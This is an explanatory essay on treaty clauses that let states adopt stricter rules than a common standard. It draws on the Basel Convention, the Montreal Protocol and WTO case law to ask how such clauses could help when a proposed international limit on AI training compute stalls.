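# Treaty clauses that let countries adopt stricter rules, and what they could do for a stalled AI compute threshold

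## What a stricter-measures clause does, and why a stalled compute threshold raises the question

Many international treaties that set a common standard for something hazardous, such as trade in toxic waste, also include a stricter-measures clause. The clause confirms that a party (a state that has joined the treaty) may adopt tougher national rules than the treaty requires. Such clauses matter most when the parties cannot agree to update the common standard, because national law is then one of the few ways a worried government can still tighten the rules.

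No treaty yet limits the computing power that a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, but several groups have drafted treaties that would. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, wrote a full draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, every party would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a computation. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

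Five years after this treaty takes effect, developers might have learned to build models just under the 10²⁴ limit that can help an amateur design a pathogen, and several parties might want the limit cut to 10²³. The draft lets the head of its technical body lower the threshold at once where delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. If either refuses, the limit returns to 10²⁴. The parties that asked for the cut may have had no vote, since the council can invite other states to its debates without giving them one.

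A government that refuses to lower the threshold may be acting in good faith. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that a lower threshold puts more actors in a position to break the rule and makes enforcement more expensive. Nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, as Scher and colleagues concede. The four published proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate would ban training above thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range.

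### What a compute threshold is and why it ages

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, above which a rule or ban applies. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens the FLOP count to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second would then be its speed. The measure appeals to regulators because developers can estimate it before training, others can verify it afterwards, and only very costly runs reach the threshold, so universities and small firms are unaffected. In existing law, crossing the threshold mostly triggers further requirements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model trained above 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and puts extra duties on its developer. The treaty drafts prohibit training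 above the threshold.

FLOP measures how much calculation goes into a model, and better algorithms and data get more capability out of the same amount. A model trained just under a fixed threshold will therefore be more capable each year. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that treaty parties have to lower the threshold once someone can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. Finke (2026) adds in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that, for the same reason, a cap on training compute would not pause AI development even if it were below what developers commonly use. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each answer. The compute thresholds that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys attach no duty to that stage.

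Compute thresholds in ordinary law already face pressure to change. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the company's models of that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic had treated 10²⁶ as a starting point when it backed a Californian AI law, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. In the other direction, Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶. Both sides assume that somebody can change the number, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) requires this of any threshold that lawmakers write into audit rules.

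### How a revision stalls

Because lists and numbers go out of date, treaty drafters tend to put them in an annex, a part of the treaty that the parties can usually revise more easily than the main text. An amendment to the main text normally needs each government to ratify it at home, often through a parliament, which can take many years. For an annex, the conference of the parties (the regular meeting where members make decisions) typically adopts a new version, which takes effect some months later for every party that has not filed an objection. Scher and colleagues place their thresholds among the treaty's definitions, but they let the technical body and the Executive Council change them without ratification, which has much the same effect.

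How far this helps depends on the voting rule. Under consensus, a decision passes if no party formally objects, so one determined government can stop it. Under majority voting, which often requires two thirds or three quarters, a lone objector can't block a decision. It may still avoid the change, because many treaties let an outvoted party opt out of a change to an annex, and the new number then binds only the parties that accept it. A government that sees AI as a matter of national security will probably insist on a veto before joining. Scher and colleagues plan for that in the council's rules, because they regard no agreement as viable without both the United States and China.

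During a deadlock, the old threshold stays in force because the parties consented to it. Unless the drafters gave it an expiry date, it does not lapse when it stops being useful. General treaty law is little help. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if those circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. An ageing threshold hardly meets this test, since the obligation stays the same and becomes easier to meet. A successful plea would also release the state from the treaty, but the state wants a stricter treaty. Such deadlocks can last a long time. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, have never amended it, as Scher and colleagues note.

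### The default freedom to be stricter

A state generally doesn't need anyone's permission to set a lower limit on its own territory. The usual authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927. The French steamer *Lotus* had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals, and Turkey arrested and convicted the French officer of the watch when the *Lotus* reached Constantinople. France argued that Turkey had to identify a rule of international law that gave it jurisdiction. Turkey replied that it could act unless a rule forbade it, and the Permanent Court of International Justice agreed. The judges reasoned that international law rests on the consent of states, so "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." Its successor, the International Court of Justice, took a similar view in 1996, when it observed that the law makes particular weapons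 illegal by prohibiting them, and that a lack of authorisation is not enough.

Under the *Lotus* principle, a party to the imagined treaty may ban runs above 10²³ FLOP at home while the common limit stays at 10²⁴, unless the treaty or the party's other obligations forbid it. The Court observed that states conclude conventions to narrow the discretion that general law leaves them, so a treaty can take this freedom away. Trade agreements are an obvious place to look for such limits.

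Territory also limits what the stricter party can do. The judgment bars a state from exercising power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule permits it, so the stricter party could not send its own inspectors to a data centre abroad. The judgment gave states more freedom to pass laws that apply to conduct abroad, but the prevailing view today is that such laws need a recognised basis, such as the nationality of the person being regulated. A country therefore has a very strong legal basis for limiting training within its borders, and a respectable argument for limiting training by its own companies overseas. It would face serious objections if it tried to regulate a foreign company's training run in a foreign country.

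### Floors, ceilings and what an express clause adds

If states already have this freedom, whether a clause confirming it is superfluous depends on whether the treaty sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a standard that parties must meet and may exceed. For example, under international labour conventions, a country that has accepted a minimum working age of fifteen may set sixteen. A ceiling is a standard that parties may not exceed in strictness, at least towards foreigners. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state may not impose design requirements on foreign merchant ships passing through its territorial waters that go beyond the generally accepted international ones. These terms can be confusing when applied to compute, because a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP is a maximum for developers but a floor in the legal sense if governments may choose a lower figure.

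Without a clause, the parties can dispute whether the treaty sets a floor or a ceiling on strictness. The government that blocked the cut to 10²³ could say that it accepted inspections and a ban above 10²⁴ in return for freedom below that line, and that a partner who tightens alone is breaking the bargain. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives this complaint some support. Its preamble refers to "seeking to preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems", on the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which affirms that all parties should share in the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology. But Article IV supports the stricter party, because it obliges parties to prohibit runs above the threshold and gives nobody a right to runs below it. Given the *Lotus* default, the stricter party has the better argument on that wording, but it would still have to win the dispute.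 An express clause settles in advance that the standard is a floor, and the complaint then loses most of its force because everyone agreed to the right to be stricter when they signed.

Drafters can also attach conditions, such as requiring a stricter party to notify the others, give scientific reasons, consult the countries it affects or stay within its other international obligations. These conditions reassure governments that fear stricter rules will be a pretext for protectionism. But a clause with conditions can leave a party with less freedom than having no clause at all, so anyone who proposes one for a compute treaty should compare it with that default before counting it as a gain.

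The clause only lets countries adopt stricter rules. Finke, who studies how an agreement to limit AI might end, envisages gradual increases in the permitted compute as the risks come under control. If the parties deadlocked over an increase, the clause would not help the countries that wanted it, because raising their own limits above the common one would breach the agreement. If a government blocked a reduction instead, the clause would not bind that government, and its developers could go on training up to the old limit.

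### Production rules, market-access rules and who pays

A country that wants to be stricter has to choose what its rule will govern. A production rule, such as a limit on training runs, governs how people make something within the country's territory. A market-access rule governs what anyone may sell or offer in the country, wherever it was made.

The choice largely decides who loses from the stricter rule. If the stricter party adopts 10²³ FLOP as a production rule, its own developers must train smaller models or move their larger runs abroad, and the owners of its data centres lose that business. A foreign rival can still train a model at five times the national limit and sell it to customers in the strict country over the internet. If the country instead forbids anyone to offer a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, domestic and foreign developers face the same rule in that market,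 but local users lose access to the stronger models. Foreign developers then have to decide whether the market is worth a separate, smaller model. It may be for a market the size of the European Union, but some developers will probably leave a small country.

The ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues is a production rule, under which each party undertakes not to conduct runs above the threshold or permit them within its jurisdiction. Such rules can affect a country's competitiveness. *An international law principle of nonregression from environmental protections* traces the promises in trade agreements not to weaken environmental law to a treaty that the United States and Jordan signed in 2000. These promises were originally meant to stop countries from lowering their protections to promote exports, since harmful production methods can be a competitive advantage. A country that tightens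 its production rules alone gives its competitors the same advantage. Barnett expects this to be a major concern in AI, where a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, and concludes that almost any sustained restraint needs international verification.

Market-access rules reduce this problem but attract legal challenges. A briefing note by TESS, a Geneva forum on trade and the environment, lists arbitrary or unjustified discrimination and disguised protectionism among the trade issues in the negotiations on a plastics treaty. A country whose developers train only small models would face the same accusations if it closed its market to large ones.

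It would also need to know how much compute was used to train a model abroad. Regulators now rely largely on the developer's word. Ansari finds that neither the European Union, the United States nor the United Kingdom has an independent technical means of verifying reported compute. A treaty could improve on that. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires parties to report every training run above 10²² FLOP to the technical body before it starts. The body would therefore already have the records needed to police a national limit of 10²³ FLOP, though it would have to agree to share them.

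## Hazardous waste: the Basel Convention and an export ban that took 24 years to enter into force

The Basel Convention controls shipments of hazardous waste between countries. Governments adopted it in 1989, after scandals in which companies from rich countries had dumped toxic waste in Africa and the Caribbean. It took effect in 1992 and had 191 parties by May 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025). Under its basic rule, a company may ship hazardous waste abroad only after the importing government has consented in writing. Many developing countries thought this rule was too weak and wanted rich countries to stop the exports. The parties adopted such a ban in 1995, but it did not enter into force until 2019. Because the Convention expressly lets parties adopt stricter rules, countries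 that supported the ban could apply it on their own in the meantime, and many did.

### What the clause permits

Under Article 4(11), nothing in the Basel Convention stops a party from imposing "additional requirements that are consistent with the provisions of this ..." and "in accordance with the rules of international law" in order to better protect human health and the environment. The quotations are from the consolidated treaty text, InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*.

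Under the first condition, a party may add to the Convention's rules but may not override them. For example, if an importer cannot complete a shipment and there is no other sound way to dispose of the waste, the exporting country has to take it back. A country that closed its border to all hazardous waste, including its own returned cargo, would break that duty. An export ban is easier to defend. Article 4(9) lets parties allow shipments only in certain circumstances, such as when the importing country needs the waste as raw material for recycling. It doesn't give recyclers a right to be supplied, so a party that allows less trade still complies with it.

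The second condition covers all international law outside the Convention, including customary law and any other treaty the party has joined, which makes the clause much narrower than it first looks. Article 4(11) establishes that the Convention does not set the maximum level of strictness, but it does not protect a stricter party from other legal objections. For waste, the most important of these come from trade law.

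Two other provisions give a strict country more help. Under Article 1, waste counts as hazardous if it is on the Convention's lists or if the law of the exporting, importing or transit country defines it as hazardous. A party reports its national definitions to the secretariat within six months of joining, and the secretariat passes them on to the other parties. Article 4(1) lets a party prohibit imports of hazardous waste, and once it has notified the other parties, they must stop their exporters from shipping to it. A poor country with few customs officers can therefore enlist exporting governments to enforce its ban.

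Under Article 6, however, if only the importing country regards a waste as hazardous, the importer and its government must notify shipments and obtain consents, which is normally the exporting side's duty. A country with a stricter definition therefore has to do more of the paperwork, unless it bans the waste outright. Even so, this mechanism is stronger than Article 4(11), which places no obligations on other countries. A compute treaty with a similar register would require other parties to stop their developers from supplying larger models to a country that had banned them.

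### A ban stuck behind a counting rule

The parties first adopted the export ban in March 1994, as an ordinary decision of their conference, according to the Basel Convention secretariat. Some governments doubted that such a decision was binding, so in September 1995 the conference adopted the ban again as a formal amendment to the treaty. This Ban Amendment added Article 4A and a new Annex VII, which covers Liechtenstein and the members of the European Union (EU) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Annex VII countries must prohibit exports of hazardous waste to all other countries. The ban on exports for final disposal had no transition period, while parties had until the end of 1997 to phase out exports for recycling. The recycling part applies only to waste that is hazardous under the Convention's own lists, so a country's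 own definition of hazardous waste does not extend it.

The Convention's rule on how many ratifications an amendment needs was badly drafted. Article 17(5) requires acceptance by three quarters of the parties "who accepted them", but doesn't say on what date to count the parties. The United Nations Secretary-General, who keeps the ratification records, normally uses the number of parties on the day each new acceptance arrives, which the legal advice quoted by the Basel Convention secretariat calls the "current time approach". Under this approach, every country that joined the Convention would raise the target, even if it had no view on the ban. By 2011 there were 178 parties, so the target would have been 134. The alternative was to fix the number at the date of adoption, 22 September 1995, when there were 87 parties, which gives a target of 66.

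Supporters of the ban preferred 66. In *Intervention BAN Amendment*, a statement to the conference, a campaign group argued that for years nobody had considered the other reading. It also repeated a point made earlier by Norway and the EU, that the parties may decide how to read their own treaty. They did so in 2011, and the secretariat's *Entry into force of the Ban Amendment* reproduces the decision, which adopts the fixed count "without prejudice to any other multilateral environmental agreement". Indonesia and Switzerland brokered the deal, and developing countries, China and the EU backed it, as the shipping magazine The Maritime Executive reported in *178 Countries Agree to Allow the Ban on Exports of Toxic Wastes*.

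Reaching 66 ratifications took another eight years, because only those by countries that had been parties in 1995 now counted. The secretariat's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts* (2019) mentions help for individual governments that had trouble ratifying. Croatia provided the last ratification needed in September 2019, and the ban entered into force on 5 December.

The parties ended the deadlock by reinterpreting the voting rule, which did not require the main opponents to change their minds. Under the current-time count, the ban would still not be in force, because it would need 144 of the convention's 191 parties and had only 104 in May 2025. The secretariat's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment* confirms that the ban does not bind countries that stayed out. Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* (2019)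 lists the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Mexico among those that had not ratified. All seven belong to the OECD, so they are among the exporters the ban was meant to restrain.

### What stricter countries did in the meantime

The EU wrote the ban into its own waste-shipment law with effect from 1998, without waiting for the amendment to enter into force. Its member states have since had to refuse exports of hazardous waste to countries outside the OECD. In September 2019, once the amendment had enough ratifications, the secretariat acknowledged that many other developed countries had also banned exports and many developing countries had banned imports.

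African governments had acted even earlier. In 1991, members of the Organisation of African Unity adopted the Bamako Convention, which prohibits imports of hazardous waste into Africa from countries that have not joined it. The convention has been in force since 1998 and also covers radioactive waste, which the Basel Convention leaves to other agreements. Pacific island states adopted a comparable treaty, the Waigani Convention, in 1995. The Basel Convention permits such regional agreements if their waste management standards are no lower than its own.

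So for most of the deadlock, an exporter in the EU faced a ban at home and often another at the destination, while an exporter in a rich country without a national ban needed only a willing buyer's consent. Regional bans also depend on customs services that can recognise prohibited cargo. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that at the 2025 conference, the African group was still complaining about the harm from electronic waste and calling on parties to implement the Ban Amendment.

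### Whether ratification reduced the trade

In *Waste of Effort?* (2014), Kellenberg and Levinson tested whether countries shipped less waste after ratifying the Convention or the Ban Amendment. According to the 2013 working-paper version, they fitted a gravity model to customs records for 124 countries from 1988 to 2008, covering 60 categories of waste and scrap. Gravity models are the usual tool for explaining trade flows, and they predict more trade between countries that have large economies and are close together.

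Kellenberg and Levinson found no clear evidence that the ban reduced waste exports from developed to developing countries. These exports were about a third lower if the exporter had ratified the ban, but governments may find it easier to ratify when their exports are falling anyway. Kellenberg and Levinson therefore compared trade between each pair of countries before and after ratification, and controlled for anything that affected all of a country's waste trade in a given year. The estimated reduction shrank to about 15 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the raw figures, total waste trade grew from 45 million tons in 1992 to 221 million in 2008, and after developed countries ratified the ban, their average shipments to developing countries doubled.

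Kellenberg and Levinson did find one effect, in a narrower set of 20 categories that consist almost entirely of hazardous material. Shipments of these from developed countries to a developing country were 44 per cent lower after the developing country had ratified the Ban Amendment. The amendment puts no duty on importers, so the importers' own restrictions probably explain the drop. Kellenberg and Levinson interpret it as self-protection, for which a country hardly needs an international agreement. They also looked for waste reaching developing countries through developed countries that had not ratified, and found no sign of it.

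These results are weaker evidence against the ban than they seem. The data end eleven years before it came into force. Customs categories also mix harmless scrap with hazardous waste, so a crushed car falls in the same category whether or not its oil has been drained. The date of ratification may also be a poor guide to when a country's rules changed. EU law applied the ban to all member states from 1998, including those that ratified years later, so comparing those countries before and after ratification would miss the earlier law's effect. The study gives good reason to doubt that ratification on its own changed much, but it cannot settle whether the national bans worked.

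### China's import ban and the plastics amendments

China's ban on plastic waste imports gave researchers a clearer test. The government announced in July 2017 that it would ban imports of several kinds of waste, including plastic and unsorted paper, and the plastics ban applied from the start of 2018. China had been taking more than 45 per cent of the world's imports of plastic and paper waste. The Basel Convention did not then control most plastic scrap, so China was using a state's ordinary freedom to refuse imports, and the Convention did not require exporting countries to help.

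Brooks, Wang and Jambeck estimated in 2018 that the ban would displace 111 million tonnes of plastic waste by 2030. It was less clear whether exporters would send it to other countries or deal with it at home. American recycling plants at first stockpiled material, sent some to landfill and collected less. Vietnam, Malaysia, Thailand and other Asian countries introduced their own temporary restrictions.

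In *Global Impact of a Unilateral Waste Trade Regulation*, Thakur measured the result with trade data from 2014 to 2020. She compared the types of waste the ban affected with rubber and leather waste, which it did not cover. Trade in the affected types fell by about a fifth on average, and plastic waste fell most. By 2020, China's own imports had fallen by more than half. The poorest 30 per cent of countries also imported 24 to 29 per cent less in 2017, probably because exporters were collecting less for shipment. By 2020, however, their imports were 39 to 56 per cent above the level Thakur would have expected without the ban.

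Economists call this kind of shift leakage, and here it was delayed. Thakur calculates that the poorer countries still gained overall, because the harm avoided from 2017 to 2019 outweighed the extra harm in 2020. Under her most cautious assumptions about the damage waste does, the net benefit by the end of 2020 was between 83 and 375 million dollars. But 2020 alone cost these countries between 71 and 322 million dollars, so another year or two like it would have erased the gain. Whether China's ban appears to have helped or harmed its poorer neighbours therefore depends on which years a study covers.

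In May 2019, while exporters were still looking for new places to send the waste, the parties to the Basel Convention brought much of the trade in plastic waste under its consent rule. Norway proposed the change, according to the official text in the UK government's *Amendments to the Basel Convention* (2024). Shipments of mixed or dirty plastic now need the importing government's consent, while clean, sorted plastic bound for proper recycling remains exempt. China's ban surely made the problem harder to ignore, but the parties were already moving in this direction. The conference had put marine litter on its work programme in the spring of 2017, before China announced the ban.

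The plastics amendments took effect on 1 January 2021, less than twenty months after adoption, whereas the Ban Amendment took 24 years. Norway proposed changes only to the annexes, which didn't need ratification, while the Ban Amendment changed the main text as well as adding an annex. Norway also asked for much less, since parties may still trade plastic waste if the importing country's government agrees.

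The EU has again gone further than the common rule. According to the European Commission's *New Waste Shipment Regulation and DIWASS platform go live* (2026), all EU exports of plastic waste outside the bloc have needed prior consent since 21 May 2026, and a ban on exports to non-OECD countries was due on 21 November. Neither the Ban Amendment nor the 2019 amendments require this ban, because it also covers clean plastic. Revolve, an environmental media outlet, reports that the ban formally runs until 21 May 2029, after which non-OECD countries may ask the EU to exempt them.

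Some of the countries these rules are meant to protect would rather have the trade. From May 2027 the EU will also stop exporting most non-hazardous waste, such as scrap metal and recovered paper, to non-OECD countries it hasn't approved as destinations. By February 2025 two dozen countries had applied for approval, Argus Media reported in *More non-OECD countries urged for EU WSR inclusion* (2025). An exporting country's stricter rule makes a decision that the importing country would otherwise make for itself, and importing countries that lose business have a motive to complain under trade law.

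### Why the clause is no defence in a trade dispute

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), forbids bans on imports and exports. Article XX lists exceptions, including one for measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Under the article's opening paragraph, known as the chapeau, a government may not apply even a necessary measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or as a disguised restriction on trade. Brazil met the necessity requirement but violated the chapeau.

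The dispute concerned retreaded tyres, which are worn tyres with a new tread. They don't last as long as new ones. Discarded tyres collect water in which disease-carrying mosquitoes breed, and they can catch fire and burn for a long time. Brazil banned imports of retreads to limit its tyre waste. Under the ban, European firms' exports to Brazil fell from more than 7,800 tonnes in 2001 to 373 tonnes in 2004, according to Tyrepress' *WTO Rules Brazil Must Allow Retread Imports* (2007). The European Communities, as the EU was then known in the WTO, brought a complaint.

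Brazil admitted that an import ban broke the GATT's general rule and relied on the exception for health. It won on this point before the panel and on appeal. The Appellate Body's report, *Brazil – Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres* (2007), starts from each WTO member's right to choose its own level of protection. The judges held that a measure as severe as an import ban must contribute materially to its goal, but that a government may show this by sound reasoning, without quantifying the contribution. They also rejected the European suggestions for managing the waste better, because landfill, stockpiling and incineration carry their own risks and recycling was too expensive to absorb enough tyres. France had successfully defended its asbestos ban against Canada under the same exception, so a strict national health rule can survive a WTO challenge.

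Brazil lost because its ban had two gaps. Brazil exempted retreads from its partners in Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, after Uruguay won a case against the ban before a Mercosur tribunal. Brazilian courts had also granted injunctions that let domestic retreaders import used tyres to make the same product that foreign companies were barred from selling. The panel thought the Mercosur exemption was acceptable as long as the quantities stayed small. The Appellate Body disagreed because the reason for treating countries differently had to relate to protecting health. Complying with a tribunal's ruling did not, since a tyre from Uruguay becomes the same waste as one from Europe.

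Brazil was partly responsible for being caught between two treaties, because it never raised a health defence before the Mercosur tribunal, even though Mercosur's rules allowed one much like the GATT's. The WTO ruling left Brazil free to keep the ban if it closed both gaps.

Brazil based its case on the exceptions in Article XX of the GATT. Article 4(11) of the Basel Convention would have added very little, even if Brazil had persuaded the judges that a retreaded tyre was waste. The clause permits only measures that accord with international law, which for a WTO member includes the GATT, so Brazil would still have had to justify its measure under Article XX. WTO panels decide whether a government has broken the WTO agreements. Another treaty may help to show that a danger is real and that other governments take it seriously, but permission under that treaty doesn't cancel a WTO obligation.

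Countries that ban a trade because a treaty requires it are in a better position than those that ban it because a treaty allows it, since they can argue that they had no choice. India drew this distinction in a submission to the WTO (2003), during negotiations on how environmental treaties relate to trade rules. It sorted the trade measures in such treaties by how binding and how precise they are, and classed stricter national measures separately, as "a right granted to a Party as opposed to an obligation". In India's view, the negotiations should cover only specific obligations in treaties already in force. That was one government's negotiating position, and the law is less clear-cut, but it suggests what supporters of the Ban Amendment gained when it entered into force in 2019. An Annex VII country that has ratified the amendment now has a duty to refuse to export hazardous waste to a willing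 buyer in a poor country, where before it had only a right to refuse.

Whether a legal duty helps justify a trade restriction depends on the duty's purpose. A binding Mercosur ruling did not help Brazil, because the ruling concerned free trade and worked against the health goal. An export ban that a waste treaty requires in order to protect health would fit Article XX far better.

If a country lowers its compute threshold alone, how far trade rules constrain it depends largely on which activity it restricts. A production rule that limits training runs at home keeps no foreign product out, so these GATT rules would hardly apply to it. The country would have to justify a market-access rule that bars foreign models trained above its limit. If foreign companies offer the models over the internet, the dispute would probably fall under the WTO's separate agreement on services, which has a similar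 exception for health and a similar test for discrimination. A government that barred large models from most countries but exempted those of an ally or trade partner would repeat Brazil's mistake, unless it could give a safety reason for the difference.

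## Ozone and refrigerant gases: the Montreal Protocol and countries that moved first

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The Protocol has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. Like the Basel Convention, it has a stricter-measures clause, but it also lets a majority of the parties tighten existing limits for everyone. The parties tightened the CFC limits quickly, so the countries that acted early were only briefly ahead of the treaty. The majority procedure did not cover the gases that later replaced CFCs, and a few governments delayed controls on them for seven years.

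### The clause and the adjustment procedure

Article 2(11) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) provides that, "notwithstanding" the articles that set the limits, "Parties may take more stringent measures than those required" by them. Nobody can therefore argue that the limits are a ceiling. The clause has neither of the Basel Convention's two conditions, and a stricter party doesn't have to notify anyone or give reasons.

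Article 2(11) sets aside only the Protocol's own control articles, so its lack of a reference to international law makes less difference than it seems to. WTO rules still apply to a ban on imported refrigerants, as they did to Brazil's ban on tyres.

The other way to tighten the rules is Article 2(9), which applies to chemicals already on the Protocol's lists. A party proposes an "adjustment", such as an earlier end date, and the secretariat circulates it at least six months before the parties meet to decide on it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the official notice and binds every party. Many treaties would let an outvoted government opt out, but under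 this one it would have to leave the Protocol to escape the change.

Under the 1987 text, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, so the biggest users could veto a decision if they acted together. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), developed countries that had joined accounted for 87 per cent of world consumption in 1986. The parties replaced this rule with the present double majority in 1990. In practice they decide by consensus, as the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency notes, but a government that holds out knows that the others could outvote it.

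The parties have to amend the Protocol to control a chemical that is not yet on its lists, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments bound all parties from September 1993, but the amendment needed twenty ratifications and could not take effect before 1994. An earlier amendment, adopted in London in 1990, had only two ratifications after a year and took effect seven months later than planned.

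If Scher and colleagues had copied Article 2(9) into their draft AI treaty, a qualified majority could lower the compute threshold over the objections of the United States or China, and neither country would be likely to join on those terms. The procedure would also apply only to what the treaty already regulated, so a treaty that limited only training would need an amendment to cover the computing used to run trained models.

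### CFC phase-outs ahead of the treaty

Some countries had restricted CFCs before there was a treaty. The United States banned them in non-essential aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans by 1981. The Protocol then required developed countries to freeze their use at 1986 levels, cut it by a fifth by 1993 and halve it by 1998.

New evidence soon showed that this schedule was too weak. A month after the signing, researchers found a strong link between the Antarctic ozone hole and a gas that forms when CFCs break down. Talbot explains in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* that even full compliance would have let chlorine in the atmosphere rise from about 3 parts per billion to 9 by 2050, while scientists expected the hole to close only if the level fell to 2. In September 1988, before the Protocol had entered into force, the head of the US Environmental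 Protection Agency (EPA) called for a complete phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

At the London meeting in June 1990, the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, wanted to end CFC use by 1997. The United States insisted on three more years, and Japan and the Soviet Union also resisted a faster schedule. The parties settled on 2000. Thirteen countries then declared that they would stop by 1997 anyway: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, West Germany, Liechtenstein, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The United States, Japan, the Soviet Union, France and the United Kingdom, all CFC producers, did not sign the declaration.

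The governments at the London meeting also passed a resolution thanking parties that had already gone further and urging others to do the same "in accordance with the spirit" of Article 2(11). A year later, seven European countries cited this resolution when they promised to end the use of several other ozone-depleting chemicals early. The clause was mainly useful politically, since states were free to do this without it. Countries that moved ahead could present their decision as part of the treaty's plan, and governments that disagreed with their timetable had already endorsed the principle of going further.

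| Date | Treaty limit for developed countries | Countries going further |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Halve CFC use by 1998 | |
| June 1990 | End it by 2000 | Thirteen countries: by 1997 |
| 1991 | No change | Germany: almost all uses by 1995 |
| November 1992 | End it by 1 January 1996 | |
| December 1992 | No change | EC: by 1 January 1995 |

The treaty's parties followed the thirteen countries and went further, adopting a date in Copenhagen that was a year earlier than the one the thirteen had promised. Within weeks, EC environment ministers moved ahead of the treaty again and also agreed to an 85 per cent cut by the start of 1994. The trade magazine report *Europe accelerates CFC phaseout, Germany scuttles eco-audit plan* describes the pressure on refrigeration and air-conditioning firms, which had increased their CFC use by 4 per cent between 1986 and 1991 and now had two years to stop. The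 European Commission (1998) confirmed that production had ended a year before the treaty required. There were exceptions for essential uses and for supplying developing countries, which had a longer deadline.

These countries lost fairly little by going first because the treaty soon required the same of others. If a company lost sales to less regulated foreign rivals, those rivals faced the same rules within a year or two. The Protocol's definition of consumption also helped. It counts production plus imports minus exports, so a country that cut its consumption to zero had to keep out foreign CFCs as well as stop using its own.

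### Seven years of blocked proposals on HFCs

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but many of them are powerful greenhouse gases. HFCs were not on the Protocol's lists, so the parties could not control them by adjustment.

Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon followed with their own. By 2012 more than half the parties formally supported action, according to *HFCs, the Montreal Protocol and the UNFCCC* (2012), a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. But opponents kept blocking it. IGSD (2016), an environmental policy institute, lists the main opponents over the years as Argentina, Brazil, India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states.

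A few countries were able to stop talks on HFCs before any bargaining began. At the 2013 meeting, India, backed by Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, objected to having HFCs on the agenda at all, according to *Montreal Protocol*, a report in the Indian magazine Down To Earth. By the spring of 2015, China, India and Brazil were ready to talk, and all 54 African countries wanted an agreement. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Pakistan and Bahrain still prevented the parties from forming a contact group, a working group that negotiates a text, HuffPost reported.

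The EU adopted its own limits in 2014. Under its regulation, companies need a quota to put HFCs on the European market, whether they make the gas in Europe or import it. The quota is measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so a gas with a stronger warming effect uses up more of it. Relative to average sales in 2009–2012, the total quota fell to 93 per cent in 2016 and 63 per cent in 2018, and was to reach 21 per cent in 2030. Bas Eickhout, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, told the magazine Accelerate Europe (2016) that the big chemical producers had lobbied hard against it, and that support from more innovative companies had helped overcome them. He also pointed out that Europe imported most of these gases, so much of the lost business was foreign.

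A government that moves first under an old domestic law can have its rules struck down in court, as happened in the United States. In July 2015, the EPA barred some HFCs from uses such as car air conditioning and supermarket refrigeration, relying on a law about ozone-depleting chemicals. A federal appeals court struck down much of the rule in August 2017 because HFCs do not deplete ozone. The country had no national phase-down of HFCs until Congress passed a new law at the end of 2020.

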